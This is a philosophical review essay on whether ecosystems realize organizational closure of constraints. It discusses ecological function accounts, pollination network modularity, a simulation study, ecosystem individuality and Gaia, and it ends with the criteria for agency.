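Earthworms are a harder case for the organizational account. Parts of North America had no native earthworms, and when people introduced them, the worms began eating the leaf litter on the forest floor. This can change the flow of nutrients so much that the forest shifts to a new regime, a different stable pattern of species and processes. During the shift, the worms undermine the existing organization, so on the organizational account eating litter becomes one of their functions only once the new regime is stable. If foresters keep the worms too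 scarce to cause a shift, it may never become one. Morrow finds this counterintuitive, because ecologists knew that eating litter was a role of earthworms before they knew that it could transform a forest.

The usual objection to causal roles is that almost anything can have one, including a goat that destroys a hillside. Morrow excludes some of these cases by counting an activity as a role function only if the species would keep doing it in the other regimes its ecosystem might realistically enter, assuming the species was still there. Deer browse wherever they live, but they overbrowse only when there are too many of them. Algae photosynthesize in both clear and murky lakes, but they form surface mats only when the water is rich in nutrients. So browsing and photosynthesis are functions, while overbrowsing and forming mats are not. The condition fits the way ecologists talk, and it doesn't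 require establishing closure.

It also gives up the idea of malfunction. Morrow thinks this is correct, because a deer in an overbrowsed forest is doing what deer always do, and the problem is that there are too many of them. Nunes-Neto, Moreno and El-Hani wanted an account that explains what a part is supposed to do, so they would see this as a loss.

Advocates of the organizational account accept that they are revising how ecologists use the word "function". They think philosophy would be of little use to science if it could never clarify scientists' concepts, and that it is worth distinguishing the parts a system maintains from outside influences on it. They could say that the worms affect the forest a great deal but do not yet have an organizational function there. That is consistent, but a different word would be less confusing, because ecologists already use "function" for roles.

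Odenbaugh's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about the word "function" than as a claim about closure. Ecologists could have good reasons to ignore closure even if it were common, just as a mechanic can explain what a fuel pump does without knowing who maintains the factory that made it. But because ecologists don't discuss closure, there is little evidence that most ecosystems are closed.

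### Disturbances, migrants and understudies

Dussault and Bouchard agree that functions are related to keeping an ecosystem going, but think closure is too strict a requirement. On their persistence account, a thing has a function if it makes its ecosystem more likely to last than alternative ecosystems that could maintain themselves in the same area.

One of their complaints is that the organizational account excludes many disturbance regimes, which are recurring patterns of fires, floods, storms and similar events. Ecologists increasingly treat these as part of how an ecosystem works, whatever their cause. The reply is that if the living things in a valley do nothing to control a flood, the flood is a boundary condition, like a fire that spreads in from elsewhere. It still belongs in any description of how the valley changes, so ecologists can accept the organizational account without ignoring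 floods.

Populations that rely on immigrants are a harder case. Ecologists call a population a "sink" if it would die out without newcomers, and a "source" if it supplies them. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* describes two imaginary islands. Species A, B and C live on one island and support one another. Species T lives on the other, but some of its members cross over and affect A, B and C. These visitors would die out without new arrivals, so their home population helps to maintain the organization on the first island, but nothing seems to flow back.

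Advocates of the organizational account would reply that if the two populations of T are parts of a metapopulation (a set of local populations connected by migration), each can have a function within that larger system. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* objects that this gives a member of T a function in relation to A, B and C even if it never migrates.

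Treating both islands as one system also doesn't create a dependence where there was none. If the home population gets nothing from the emigrants or the other island, it enables the visitors without depending on them, like the flask that holds a culture of bacteria and contributes to the loop from outside. But emigration might benefit the population that stays behind. Some source populations would grow much larger if their surplus members couldn't leave, and crowding might then destroy their food. In that case the dependence could run both ways, but this would have to be shown for each species.

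The persistence account also works well for species that matter only in emergencies. In Samoa, many trees rely on two species of fruit bat and several pigeons and doves to spread their seeds. Cyclones and fires damaged the forests in the early 1990s, and the population of one bat fell by 90 percent while that of the other fell by less than 10 percent. Animals that had previously spread fewer seeds then took over, which helped the forest regenerate. Dussault and Bouchard argue that such backup species have a function as soon as their presence makes the forest more likely to survive a future storm, even if they have never been needed. Under the organizational account, the bats and birds can have a function because they were already spreading some seeds. The account has more trouble with a species that has always been dormant, because such a species depends on the forest but does not yet maintain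 any part of it.

Lean objects that nobody can say whether an ecosystem has persisted without saying what makes it the same ecosystem. His example is dry sclerophyll forests, which are Australian forests of hard-leaved trees. The government of New South Wales lists ten kinds, each with its own mix of species. To find out whether salty soil helps such a forest persist, an ecologist would have to compare it with a similar forest on less salty soil, but any two of these forests differ in many other ways. The ecologist would also have to decide whether a forest that has lost some species and gained others is still the same forest. Biologists who study an animal have an easier task because they can compare it with other members of its species.

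Dussault and Bouchard concede that persistence may not be measurable until someone specifies these conditions. They would recognize many overlapping ecosystems in one place, as long as each is useful for some purpose. Lean replies that this makes the problem worse, because a single change might help some of those ecosystems persist and harm others.

Morrow adds that the account reduces every role to one effect, which fits badly with ecosystems that are not resilient. Many coral reefs may be close to collapse, but ecologists still assign roles to the species living on them. In their 2025 paper, Dussault and Bouchard acknowledge such challenges to the link between function and persistence but defer their reply.

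Closure, unlike persistence, offers a way to identify the system, which consists of the constraints that depend on one another, wherever they are. But this only helps once researchers know which constraints those are, and for a large ecosystem they mostly don't.

### Looking for closure in pollination networks

Advocates of the organizational account suggest looking for larger closed systems by starting with ecologists' records of which animals visit which flowers. These records form a network in which each species is a point, and an animal and a plant are linked if someone has seen the animal visit the plant. A module is a group of species with more links to one another than to the rest of the network. The network is significantly modular if it divides into such groups more clearly than chance would explain.

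In *The modularity of pollination networks*, Olesen, Bascompte, Dupont and colleagues (2007) analysed 51 networks with almost 10,000 species and 20,000 links in total. Of these networks, 29 were significantly modular, including all those with more than 150 species and none with fewer than 50. In the modular networks, about 60 percent of links connected species in the same module. A typical network had about nine modules, and the average module had 32 species, 26 animals and six plants. Fewer than one module in ten consisted of just one animal species and one plant species.

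The advocates take this as evidence that closed systems could be larger and more numerous than Lean thinks. If species in a module interact mostly with one another, they are more likely to depend on one another, so modules are a sensible place to look for closure. But there are several reasons why a module is not yet a closed system:

- **A visit may not help the plant.** Olesen and colleagues counted every animal that visited a flower as a pollinator, but some visitors take nectar without carrying pollen.
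- **A link doesn't show dependence.** An insect might feed on a flower that it could easily do without, and the plant might have many other pollinators.
- **Modules can form for other reasons.** Two insects may belong to the same module because they are closely related, or because they both live in the damp corner of a meadow.
- **The network covers only one kind of interaction.** Plants also need nutrients from the soil, and many insects need somewhere to nest. Species that look isolated in a record of flower visits may depend on many others in different ways.

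To test for closure, a researcher would have to replace each link with arrows showing which species needs which. Some of the modules that Olesen and colleagues found are star-shaped, with one species in the middle, usually a plant, and between 3 and 51 others linked only to it. If all the insects in such a module need the plant for food, but the plant can set enough seed without them, all the arrows point the same way and the module is not closed. If the plant also needs the insects as a group, but could lose any one insect species, the plant and the group may be closed.

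Two species can belong to the same closed system without each depending directly on the other. A bee might need a plant that relies on a different insect, as long as the chain of dependence eventually leads back to the bee. Many partnerships between plants and pollinators are lopsided, but a module made up of them could still be closed. This helps the advocates' case, but it also means researchers can't detect closure by studying one pair of species at a time.

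The advocates describe modules as only a first step. One of their proposals for the next step is to use equations like those for foxes and rabbits. In a closed version, each population would shrink without some other population in the set. Such a model would make the predictions of closure clear, but ecologists would still have to measure real populations to test them. Olesen's results show that many large pollination networks have an internal structure, but not whether any of the modules maintains itself.

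### A simulated community

Peck and Heiss's *Can constraint closure provide a generalized understanding of community dynamics in ecosystems?* approaches the question with a computer model. The model tracks the flow of species through a community, rather than the flow of carbon or nitrogen. Its constraints are Vellend's four processes, mutualism between species, and occasional disasters that wipe out species regardless of how well adapted they are.

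The model is a grid in which each cell stands for a niche, a set of conditions that suits some species better than others. Each cell has a number, and each species has a preferred number. The further apart these numbers are, the more likely the species is to go extinct in that cell. Species can move to neighbouring cells, compete, form partnerships and give rise to new species. Peck and Heiss ran the model with all 64 combinations of the six processes switched on or off. They repeated this 2,000 times with different settings, and each run lasted 500 steps.

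When all six processes were off, the average risk of extinction stayed at its starting level. As more were switched on, the risk fell and varied less, and it was lowest with all six. A measure of evenness, based on how many different functional groups shared a cell, was highest with three processes. Peck and Heiss connect this peak to the idea that closure needs at least three constraints. They take the results as evidence that closure can in principle stabilize a community.

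The results suggest that these processes together can make a community more stable, but closure is probably not the reason. In a closed set, each constraint depends on another for its upkeep. In the model, the researchers can switch on any of the six processes without the others, so none needs another to exist. A more ordinary explanation for the fall in extinctions is that selection and competition remove species that are badly matched to their cells. Peck and Heiss found that these two processes had the most effect on the risk of extinction.

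The result for three processes doesn't help much either. Two constraints that maintain each other are enough for closure under the definition Montévil and Mossio use. Drift and dispersal also may not be constraints, because both look more like processes. Peck and Heiss themselves say that the model is not a "knockdown argument". A better test would make each constraint wear out unless another renewed it, and measure whether the community lasted longer when the dependences formed a loop.

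### Gas leaks and billiard balls

Garson makes the opposite complaint, that closure is too easy to find. Besides panic disorder, he gives the example of a laboratory gas leak that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. If a thing has a function whenever its effects help it to persist, then the leak's function is to knock out scientists, which is absurd. This is known as the liberality objection.

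Garson criticizes a simplified version of the organizational account, and the full definition excludes the leak. The hole in the pipe steers the gas, so it might count as a constraint, but nothing in the laboratory makes or repairs the hole, which stays open because nobody closes it. Mossio and Moreno use billiard balls to make a similar point. On a table without friction, the balls could keep colliding forever, each helping to cause the others' movement, but the collisions don't produce or preserve the balls.

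Autocatalytic sets are a better example for Garson. Two kinds of molecule that speed up each other's production satisfy the definition, but few people would say that they are alive or that anything has gone wrong if they stop. Advocates of the organizational account accept that such sets are closed, and even use them as a model for ecosystems. This is a serious problem if closure was supposed to distinguish living things from everything else, but less so if closure is only one of several properties that organisms have and some other systems share. In that case, learning that an ecosystem is closed tells us less about it than the comparison with a living body might suggest.

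The advocates answer Lean by emphasizing that closure requires little, since most of the influences on a system can come from outside. They answer Garson by emphasizing that closure requires constraints that maintain one another, which rules out most loops. These answers stress opposite things, but they are compatible as long as both use the same standard of dependence. The risk is that the advocates will count any helpful effect as dependence for a large forest, but require production or repair for a gas leak.

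*Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* questions whether it matters if an account is too liberal or too strict. The paper tests the selected-effects, causal-role, organizational and persistence accounts on its two islands, and argues that none of them can clearly separate functions from everything else. It attributes this to the test, which assumes that ecosystems have sharp boundaries, when most don't. Each account still helps to explain something about the islands. For instance, the causal-role account can explain how T helps the other species recover after a storm, even though those species might later crowd T out.

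This is a good argument for tolerance about the word "function". Even a general concept can be useful if it leads researchers to ask better questions, and they can add details for each case. But the argument is less convincing as a defence of loose claims about closure. Calling a meadow closed means that certain things in it maintain one another. Someone who wrongly believes that the bees in a meadow need its clover will wrongly predict what happens to them when a farmer ploughs up the clover. The account should at least be strict enough to avoid mistakes like this.

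### What fieldwork can settle

Many disagreements about closure depend on facts that ecologists could discover. In a meadow, for example, they could find out whether clover sets less seed without bumblebees, whether the bumblebees decline without clover, and whether this relationship lasts as the other species change. They could also find out whether a population that sends out migrants gains anything from doing so. There is decent evidence for parts of such loops in small systems like the bromeliad. For large ecosystems, the evidence so far is mostly networks and models that are compatible with closure but don't establish it, so it is too early to say whether most ecosystems are closed or only small ones.

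Other disagreements would remain even if ecologists knew all of this. Suppose they found that the clover produces a fifth less seed without the bumblebees but survives anyway. No further measurement would tell them whether the clover "depends" on the bumblebees, because, as with the bromeliad and its spiders, the answer depends on whether the word means needing something or only being helped by it. That choice also affects how many ecosystems count as closed. Ecologists would also have to choose whether to call a forest closed when it merely contains a few closed groups of species, and whether to reserve the word "function" for parts that the ecosystem maintains in return.

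## Why is a closed ecosystem not thereby an individual?

If ecologists showed that a wood contains a closed set of constraints, they would know that some of its trees, fungi and insects maintain one another, but not whether the wood is an individual. An individual here is a unit that sets its own boundary with its surroundings, and that an observer can tell apart from other things and follow through time. An oak meets these conditions fairly well. It is hard even to say how many closed systems the wood contains, partly because of how closure is defined.

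### Five constraints and two loops

Imagine a valley with trees on one slope. The trees feed sugar to fungi on their roots, and the fungi supply the trees with minerals. In the stream below, insects shred the trees' fallen leaves. The fragments wash into a pond, where bacteria live partly on them and partly on substances that algae release. The algae in turn need nutrients that the bacteria release. If an arrow runs from each constraint to whatever depends on it, the valley looks like this:

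fungi ⇄ trees → stream insects → bacteria ⇄ algae

All five meet both conditions for closure, since each is enabling and dependent. But the valley contains two loops with a one-way link between them, because the stream insects get nothing back from the pond. If the bacteria and algae died, the insects would keep shredding leaves, and the trees and fungi would be unaffected.

Strict closure, as Montévil and Mossio (2015) define it, also rules out sets that can be split into two closed sets. If a split must place every member in one of the two sets, the five constraints cannot be split this way, because the insects fit into neither set. They enable nothing on the slope and depend on nothing in the pond. The five constraints therefore count as one closed system.

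The same condition also rejects sets it should accept. If we remove the insects and instead make the trees and the algae depend on each other, the four remaining constraints are more tightly connected than the original five, because each depends on all the others, directly or through a chain. Yet the condition rejects this set because it divides into two closed pairs, trees with fungi and algae with bacteria. Montévil and Mossio presumably intended neither result, since they note that real organisms contain many closed loops within the larger whole.

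A better condition requires a chain of dependence from every member of the set to every other. Mathematicians call such a set strongly connected. In the original valley, the trees and fungi form one such set, the bacteria and algae form another, and the insects belong to neither. In the version without insects, all four constraints form a single such set.

This still doesn't settle which set to choose, because small strongly connected sets can sit inside larger ones, as the heart and lungs do in the body. The natural rule is to take the largest sets, which never overlap in any given diagram. If two of them shared a member, chains through that member would connect everything in one with everything in the other, so they would be one set. The rule is mathematically tidy, but it causes trouble in ecology, where species often have ties to several groups at once.

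### The largest closed system

Montévil and Mossio count only the largest set of constraints as closed, for a practical reason. Nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism. If every set that looked closed on an incomplete list counted, parts of an animal would be closed systems in their own right. If the list had to be complete, almost nothing would count. So they apply the rule to whatever description is available and call the sets it picks out "maximally closed systems".

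This works reasonably well for a mammal. When physiologists discover a new enzyme, it usually belongs to the same animal as the enzymes they already knew. In the valley, one discovery could change the boundaries between systems. Suppose an ecologist found that midges feed on the algae, fly uphill and die among the trees in large enough numbers to fertilise them. The trees would then depend on the algae by way of the midges, completing a circle of dependence. The two closed systems and the stray insects would now count as one system, even though nothing in the valley had changed except what people knew about it.

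An ecologist who studies pollination will also draw different arrows than one who studies nitrogen. Peacock, in *Ecosystems*, notes that the meaning of "ecosystem" is controversial, and that a few writers, such as Sagoff, doubt that the term marks any non-arbitrary distinction. The rule of the largest closed system partly answers that doubt. It gives a definite result for any description, but it doesn't determine which description to use.

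The rule also turns two organisms that depend directly on each other into a single closed system. Montévil and Mossio accept that this would be a serious weakness, since organisms so often depend on one another. One of their replies is that closures can be nested. A single cell in the wall of a blood vessel does not noticeably affect blood flow, but the many cells that form the vessel do. The cell can therefore maintain itself through its own constraints while the tissues maintain the body, and the two closures stay separate.

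They suggest that ecosystems might be a further level of this kind. That is plausible for a meadow, where the clover depends on the bee population but hardly on any one bee. The bromeliad fits less well because a single plant is one of the constraints, so whatever keeps that plant alive also helps to keep the ecosystem going. This makes it hard to separate the ecosystem from an organism in it, even though the bromeliad was the example that best supported closure in ecology.

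### Closure by degrees

Montévil and Mossio propose a way to find the boundaries between organisms that depend on each other one to one. They start with a small region inside one organism and expand it, counting K(V), the number of dependences within the region's volume V that belong to the larger closed system. If two cells each contain 40 such dependences and share two more, the count rises quickly to 40 as the region fills the first cell, stays level across the gap, and rises to 80 as the region takes in the second. It reaches 82 once the region includes the shared dependences. The count stops rising at the boundaries between the cells, even though the pair forms one closed system. Montévil and Mossio call this packing of dependences in space a "tendency to closure".

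If someone could carry out this procedure in a wood, the count would presumably rise steeply inside each tree, beetle and toadstool, and slowly between them. This would identify the organisms, but there is no reason to expect a sharp change at the edge of the wood.

Advocates of ecological closure have since given "tendency to closure" a broader meaning, which this report uses from here on. A module has a tendency to closure if it is cohesive but still depends on other modules of a larger closed system. Its parts don't have to be close together, so the bees and flowers scattered along a valley could form a module. The broader meaning lets ecologists discuss functions within a module before they have mapped everything it depends on, but they have to decide how cohesive a module must be. In the modular pollination networks that Olesen and colleagues studied, about 40 percent of links ran between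 modules, and the theory provides no way to judge whether that is too many.

The advocates also propose to measure a system's degree of closure by counting how many of the constraints acting on it are both enabling and dependent. In the original valley, that count would be five, even though the stream insects belong to no loop. It would be better to count only constraints that depend on each other, directly or through other constraints. A simple count also tends to increase with size, so a large, loosely connected wood could score higher than a small, tightly connected pond.

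El-Hani and colleagues instead suggest dividing the number of constraints that are both enabling and dependent by the number that are only one or the other and so connect the system to its surroundings. A pond with six constraints of the first kind and twelve of the second would have a ratio of 0.5, and a bromeliad with six and three would have a ratio of 2. El-Hani and colleagues present the ratio as a measure of openness, though a higher ratio means a less open system. On their view, a less open system is more of an individual.

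The ratio depends on how finely ecologists divide the ecosystem. If two outside constraints act on the model of producers, consumers and decomposers, the ratio is 3 to 2, or 1.5. If an ecologist then lists fungi, bacteria and earthworms separately instead of as decomposers, and each is both enabling and dependent, the ratio becomes 5 to 2, or 2.5. The ecosystem is no more of an individual than before. El-Hani and colleagues say that the idea needs further development, and it would at least need a rule for what counts as one constraint. Physiologists face the same problem, but they agree more about where one organ ends and another begins.

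### Borrowed and shared constraints

Even when the list of constraints is agreed, it can be unclear which system a constraint belongs to. *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems* (Bich 2019) discusses cases where a system relies on something outside itself, or where two systems share a part. A part is inside a system's functional boundary if the system maintains it and it helps to maintain the system. This boundary needn't follow a physical surface. El-Hani and colleagues point out that a gut bacterium is functionally outside the animal if it takes from the animal without contributing anything, or contributes without depending on the animal.

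Bich's example of borrowing comes from the origin of life. In open water, two molecules that speed up each other's production would drift apart, but a tiny pore in a rock could keep them together. The molecules need the pore but don't help produce it, so it is outside their functional boundary. Bich concludes that a system can determine which parts belong to it without being self-sufficient.

A system's boundary moves if the system starts to control what it borrows, as when fire-adapted shrubs come to influence the pattern of burning. There may be no exact moment when this happens, because plants' influence on fire can increase gradually over many generations.

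Organisms that share parts are harder to deal with. Certain soil fungi grow into the root cells of plants, where both partners control the development of the surface through which they exchange nutrients. The crustacean *Cymothoa exigua* cuts off the blood supply to a fish's tongue until the tongue falls off, then attaches itself to the stump and serves as a replacement. Bich holds that organisms in such partnerships can keep their own closure while also belonging to a wider functional network. This is sensible, but it conflicts with a strict reading of the rule that only the largest closed system counts. Keeping both his view and the rule requires allowing nested systems or degrees of closure.

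Hernández and Vecchi (2019), in *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*, ask whether A, B, or the partnership is closed when organisms A and B come to share a constraint. Their answer depends on the case. The marine bacterium *Prochlorococcus* has lost the genes for an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, which can kill a pure culture within hours. It survives because other microbes remove the peroxide from the water. Those microbes don't need *Prochlorococcus*, so the dependence is not mutual, and Hernández and Vecchi see no reason to treat the partnership as an individual.

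Hernández and Vecchi give a different answer for the sea slug *Elysia chlorotica*, which eats algae and keeps their chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis, working inside its gut cells. The slug can then live for months on the sugars the chloroplasts make. Hernández and Vecchi argue that the slug also makes proteins that the chloroplasts need, so each helps to maintain the other. They describe this as two systems of constraints merging, and think that the more complete the merger, the more reason there is to call the partnership an individual. Montévil and Mossio illustrate the tendency to closure with cells that are each more complex than their partnership. Hernández and Vecchi criticize this example because they think the slug and its chloroplasts are more complex together than separately.

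An ecosystem is usually much further from a merger than the slug is. Bich distinguishes partnerships in which organisms control one another's internal processes from ecosystems, in which they control others' external conditions. A beaver dam changes how much water reaches a willow, but the willow still controls what happens inside its own cells. The same is true when organisms feed one another or build nests and webs. Such effects can be essential to survival and can form a closed loop, but each organism still controls most of its own upkeep.

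Sharing is also much more widespread in ecosystems. Suppose a population of bees pollinates two meadows and needs the flowers in both. Under the rule of the largest closed system, the two meadows are one system because the bees link them through chains of dependence. If a third meadow shares a bird with the second, the system may grow to include it. In the pollination networks, about 11 percent of species were "connectors" that linked several modules, and another 1 percent were hubs with many links both inside and outside their own module. Not all of those links represent dependence, but if even some do, separate modules could merge into one very large system. To treat the meadows as separate systems, an ecologist would have to ignore the weaker dependences, and closure itself provides no threshold for doing so.

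### Why ecosystems hold together less well

The members of an ecosystem can often leave it. A fox that moves to another wood can go on living much as before, but a liver can't live on its own outside a body. If someone felled the wood, many of its birds and insects would find homes elsewhere, although the organization they had belonged to would be gone. We would expect this if each organism keeps its own closure and relies on the ecosystem mainly for outside conditions. The difference isn't absolute, because some species depend on one place or one partner.

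Ecosystems and organisms also became organized in different ways. An animal's cells normally descend from one fertilized egg and live or die together, so natural selection can favour cells that do something useful for the body. Bees and clover belong to separate lineages, and the bee's long tongue and the clover's scent each spread because they helped the species that had them. When the two later maintain each other in a meadow, their organization is largely a by-product of selection on each population.

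An ecosystem such as a meadow doesn't leave offspring the way an organism does. This doesn't prevent closure, which depends on what maintains the parts now, but it does mean that selection on a species has no general tendency to preserve the ecosystem. Boyle et al. (2025) acknowledge that local selection often favours traits that eventually destabilize chemical or climatic conditions on a large scale. The usual explanation of why organisms have parts that keep them distinct from their surroundings, such as membranes and immune systems, also doesn't apply to ecosystems. Those parts could develop over many generations because organisms that had them left more offspring.

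Boyle et al. argue that selection can also act on patterns of interaction between life and its environment, even if the patterns never reproduce. Patterns that undermine themselves disappear, so those that remain tend to be durable. This could help explain why stable ecosystems are common. It is harder to see how it could build something as intricate as an immune system, because a pattern that only persists doesn't pass on small improvements to copies of itself.

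### Individuals in a weaker sense

None of this settles whether ecosystems are individuals, because people use "individual" in more and less demanding senses. The philosopher Philippe Huneman defends a weak sense. Roughly, a set of things is a weak individual if its members interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside. What counts as a strong interaction depends on the theory in use. For example, strength might be how much one population affects the growth of another. A high threshold picks out small, tight groups, and a lower one picks out larger groups that contain them. The individual's boundary is sharp if the interactions weaken abruptly at some point and fuzzy if they fade slowly.

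On this view, we find out by measurement whether an ecosystem is more or less individual than an organism. Huneman thinks some tightly integrated ecosystems could turn out to be more individual than some organisms, such as slime moulds. But natural selection does not act on ecosystems as units, so they are not individuals in the stronger sense that evolutionary biologists often use.

Weak individuality and closure don't always coincide. Foxes and rabbits may interact strongly, so they could belong to the same weak individual, but the rabbits would do very well without the foxes. Two populations that maintain each other might also interact even more strongly with a third that gives them nothing. An observer can pick out a weak individual, but the observer chooses the threshold, so the ecosystem hasn't set its own boundary.

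Lean (2018), in *Indexically Structured Ecological Communities*, argues that communities are seldom, if ever, biological individuals. The populations in a community do not occupy the same areas, so they share no common boundary, and they rarely have lasting roles in regulating the community as a whole. Lean instead identifies a community by starting with some populations of interest and following their causal connections outward. "Indexical" means that the community identified depends on the starting point, as the place that "here" refers to depends on who says it. Someone who starts with the otters in a valley may identify a different community from someone who starts with the oaks. Both communities are real networks worth studying, but neither is the valley's single correct community.

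Closure would avoid the relativity that Lean describes if ecologists knew all the dependences. In the original valley, someone who started with the trees and someone who started with the fungi would then reach the same closed system. In practice, they would first have to decide which processes to study, how to group the species and how weak a dependence can be and still count. Those decisions bring back much of the relativity, so the two approaches are more similar than they appear.

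El-Hani and colleagues take a more favourable view, holding that closure can individuate living systems, including ecosystems, and that individuality comes in degrees. For them, a set of books on a shelf isn't an individual, a human being is a clear example of one, and an ecosystem lies somewhere in between. They don't think this makes an ecosystem a superorganism, because ecosystems are less cohesive and integrated than typical organisms.

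El-Hani and colleagues also explain how a system can remain the same while its parts change. It persists if the pattern of dependences stays sufficiently similar, if the same roles continue to be filled, or both. So a wood can change its species and still be the same wood. There must also be continuity, with each stage overlapping the next, because two distant woods might have the same pattern and roles. For living things, they add a history of descent from common ancestors. That is straightforward for an oak, but the hundreds of species in a wood have separate histories of descent and may have arrived at different times.

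The claim that ecosystems can have closure without individuality does not neutrally summarize what proponents of closure believe. Nunes-Neto and colleagues listed the individuality of ecological systems among the subjects of their 2018 work. Moreno and Mossio, whom El-Hani and colleagues quote, conjecture that "closure in fact defines biological individuality". If they are right, a closed ecosystem would by definition be an individual, even if only a weak one.

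The distinction between closure and individuality depends on what it takes to set a boundary. Closure determines which constraints belong together, which Bich calls specifying a functional boundary from within. But a functional boundary may mean only that some things depend on one another and others don't. A cell has more than that, because one of its own constraints, the membrane, separates the inside from the outside, and the rest of the cell maintains the membrane. The two molecules in the origin-of-life example have a functional boundary but nothing like a membrane, so closure doesn't guarantee an individual in the sense used here. The argument depends only on ecosystems not being individuals in that sense.

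Some ecosystems come closer to being individuals than others. Beavers build and repair the dam that holds back their pond, and the pond protects the beavers. If the other conditions for closure hold, the dam is a constraint that the system maintains and that forms part of its boundary. A tank bromeliad also grows the leaves that enclose its pool, though in that case one organism mainly produces the boundary. These ecosystems might count as individuals to some degree because of the boundaries they maintain, but closure alone would not be enough, since a closed meadow might have no comparable boundary. Even a clearly bounded ecosystem might not be an agent, because an agent must also modulate its interactions with its surroundings.

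### Superorganisms and the living planet

Others make much stronger claims. Clements's comparison of plant communities to organisms still has defenders. Lane's *Ecosystems as Chimeras* (2018) develops an idea from Robert Rosen, one of the theorists behind the modern notion of closure. In biology, a chimera is an individual made from parts of two or more organisms. Lane argues that the populations in an ecosystem can likewise form "a new individual with a purpose", which is to survive and persist. In Lane's account, they do this by taking on roles that the others can't fill for themselves, and by changing the environment in ways that feed back on them all.

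Lane applies this to the plankton of Narragansett Bay in the United States, first with diagrams of which groups increase or reduce which others, then with a thought experiment about how the whole food web might obtain energy, stay intact and anticipate change. Lane says some of the consequences are unproven but worth considering because they would be important if true. The diagrams can show that populations affect one another, but populations can also do this in a closed system that isn't an individual, or in a system that isn't closed.

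Having a purpose wouldn't make an ecosystem an individual either. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2017) suggests that, on the organizational account, ecosystems might realise closure and so be teleological, or directed at an end. That end is the system's own maintenance, and being directed at it requires no intention or plan. Someone who accepts this can agree with Lane that an ecosystem has a purpose in this thin sense and still deny that it is a new individual.

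The largest candidate is the Earth. James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis began from the observation that the atmosphere stays far from chemical equilibrium, which he took as a sign that life is a planetary phenomenon. *Closure of Constraints in the Earth System* applies closure to this idea. It acknowledges that attempts to individuate ecosystems by closure have met persistent difficulties, but proposes that the planet may be an easier case. It attributes closure to the cycles of carbon, water and other substances together, because each cycle keeps its substance moving and regulates its level only while the others are working. This is compatible with the view that the water cycle alone is not closed, but the proposal would need to identify the constraints that steer each cycle and show that they maintain one another.

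Some theorists go further and describe the Earth as autopoietic, or self-making. They support this with a simplified model of the Earth's chemistry, in which they found networks of reactions that produce their own ingredients. This is suggestive, but such a network is not yet a closure of constraints.

Stability is not sufficient evidence either. *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* describes natural selection among a population of competing biospheres as implausible, and points out that feedback and self-organization can make a system stable without such selection. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature through feedback, but the warm room doesn't repair the thermostat. Moreno, El-Hani and Saborido (2026), in *From geochemical to biogeochemical cycles*, therefore look for criteria that separate closure from mere feedback. They also argue that ecological organization is more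 than a setting for organisms and helps to constitute their autonomy. Two of them co-wrote the 2014 proposal, and on their new view even an oak is less self-contained than the usual contrast between organisms and ecosystems implies.

The planet has no neighbouring biospheres to share species with, so its boundary is fairly clear, unlike a wood's, and it is easy to follow through time. But the atmosphere and oceans are held in place mainly by gravity, which living things don't produce or maintain. The ozone layer is a partial exception, because it forms from oxygen that comes largely from photosynthesis, and it protects life on land from ultraviolet light. If a closed Earth sets any part of its own boundary, the ozone layer would be the best example.

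## What does agency require beyond closure?

Suppose that life on Earth is closed, and that the ozone layer counts as a boundary it makes for itself. The Earth might then be an individual of some kind, but that wouldn't mean it does anything. Philosophers disagree about what doing something involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, the standard theory ties action to intention and explains intentional action by the mental states that cause it. That rules out anything without a mind. But the entry adds that some beings seem to be agents even though they can't act intentionally. Theorists of closure want a definition of agency that covers these beings, including bacteria.

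### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start from a plain description. An agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from this:

1. **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
2. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings.
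3. **Normativity.** The system regulates that interaction by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient, and they test them on five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the exchange benefits the cell | No |
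| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails the first condition because only the container holds it together. A table, pen, computer and lamp also fail it, since they form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call a robot an agent because its parts are joined together and a designer finds its behaviour useful, and that these reasons are just as weak.

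The second condition is harder to define. One might think the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Another idea is to look for statistical signs that changes in the agent precede changes in its surroundings. This works badly for someone who dives off a cliff. Apart from a split second at the start, a dive is physically much like an accidental fall. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry as modulation, which they express in three equations. In simplified form:

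- dS/dt = F(S, E)
- dE/dt = G(S, E)
- Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its surroundings. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each state affects how the other changes. These effects depend on background conditions, and p stands for some of them. In the third equation, the system itself changes p during a certain period. In the dive, S includes the state of the diver's muscles, and the jump changes p by ending the diver's contact with the ground. Gravity then causes the fall. An agent has to make such changes systematically and repeatedly, though not all the time.

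The third condition excludes the tremor, which comes from the person's own body but isn't subject to a norm. Planets can't fail to follow the laws of nature, whereas a bacterium can fail to reach food it needs. Meeting a norm isn't enough for agency either. The kitten's body needs to stay warm, but its mother warms it. Similarly, surgery can save a patient, but the patient doesn't perform it.

None of this requires an agent to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that habits or patterns of brain activity could form self-maintaining networks. But they exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a program that optimizes a function someone else chose.

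### Closure as individuality

A closed ecosystem might meet the first condition more easily than its lack of a clear boundary suggests. In their formal definition, Barandiaran and colleagues say that a network of processes constitutes an individual if each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. This is nearly the definition of closure, but for processes instead of constraints. It is much less demanding than the sense of "individual" used so far, which requires a system to set its own boundary.

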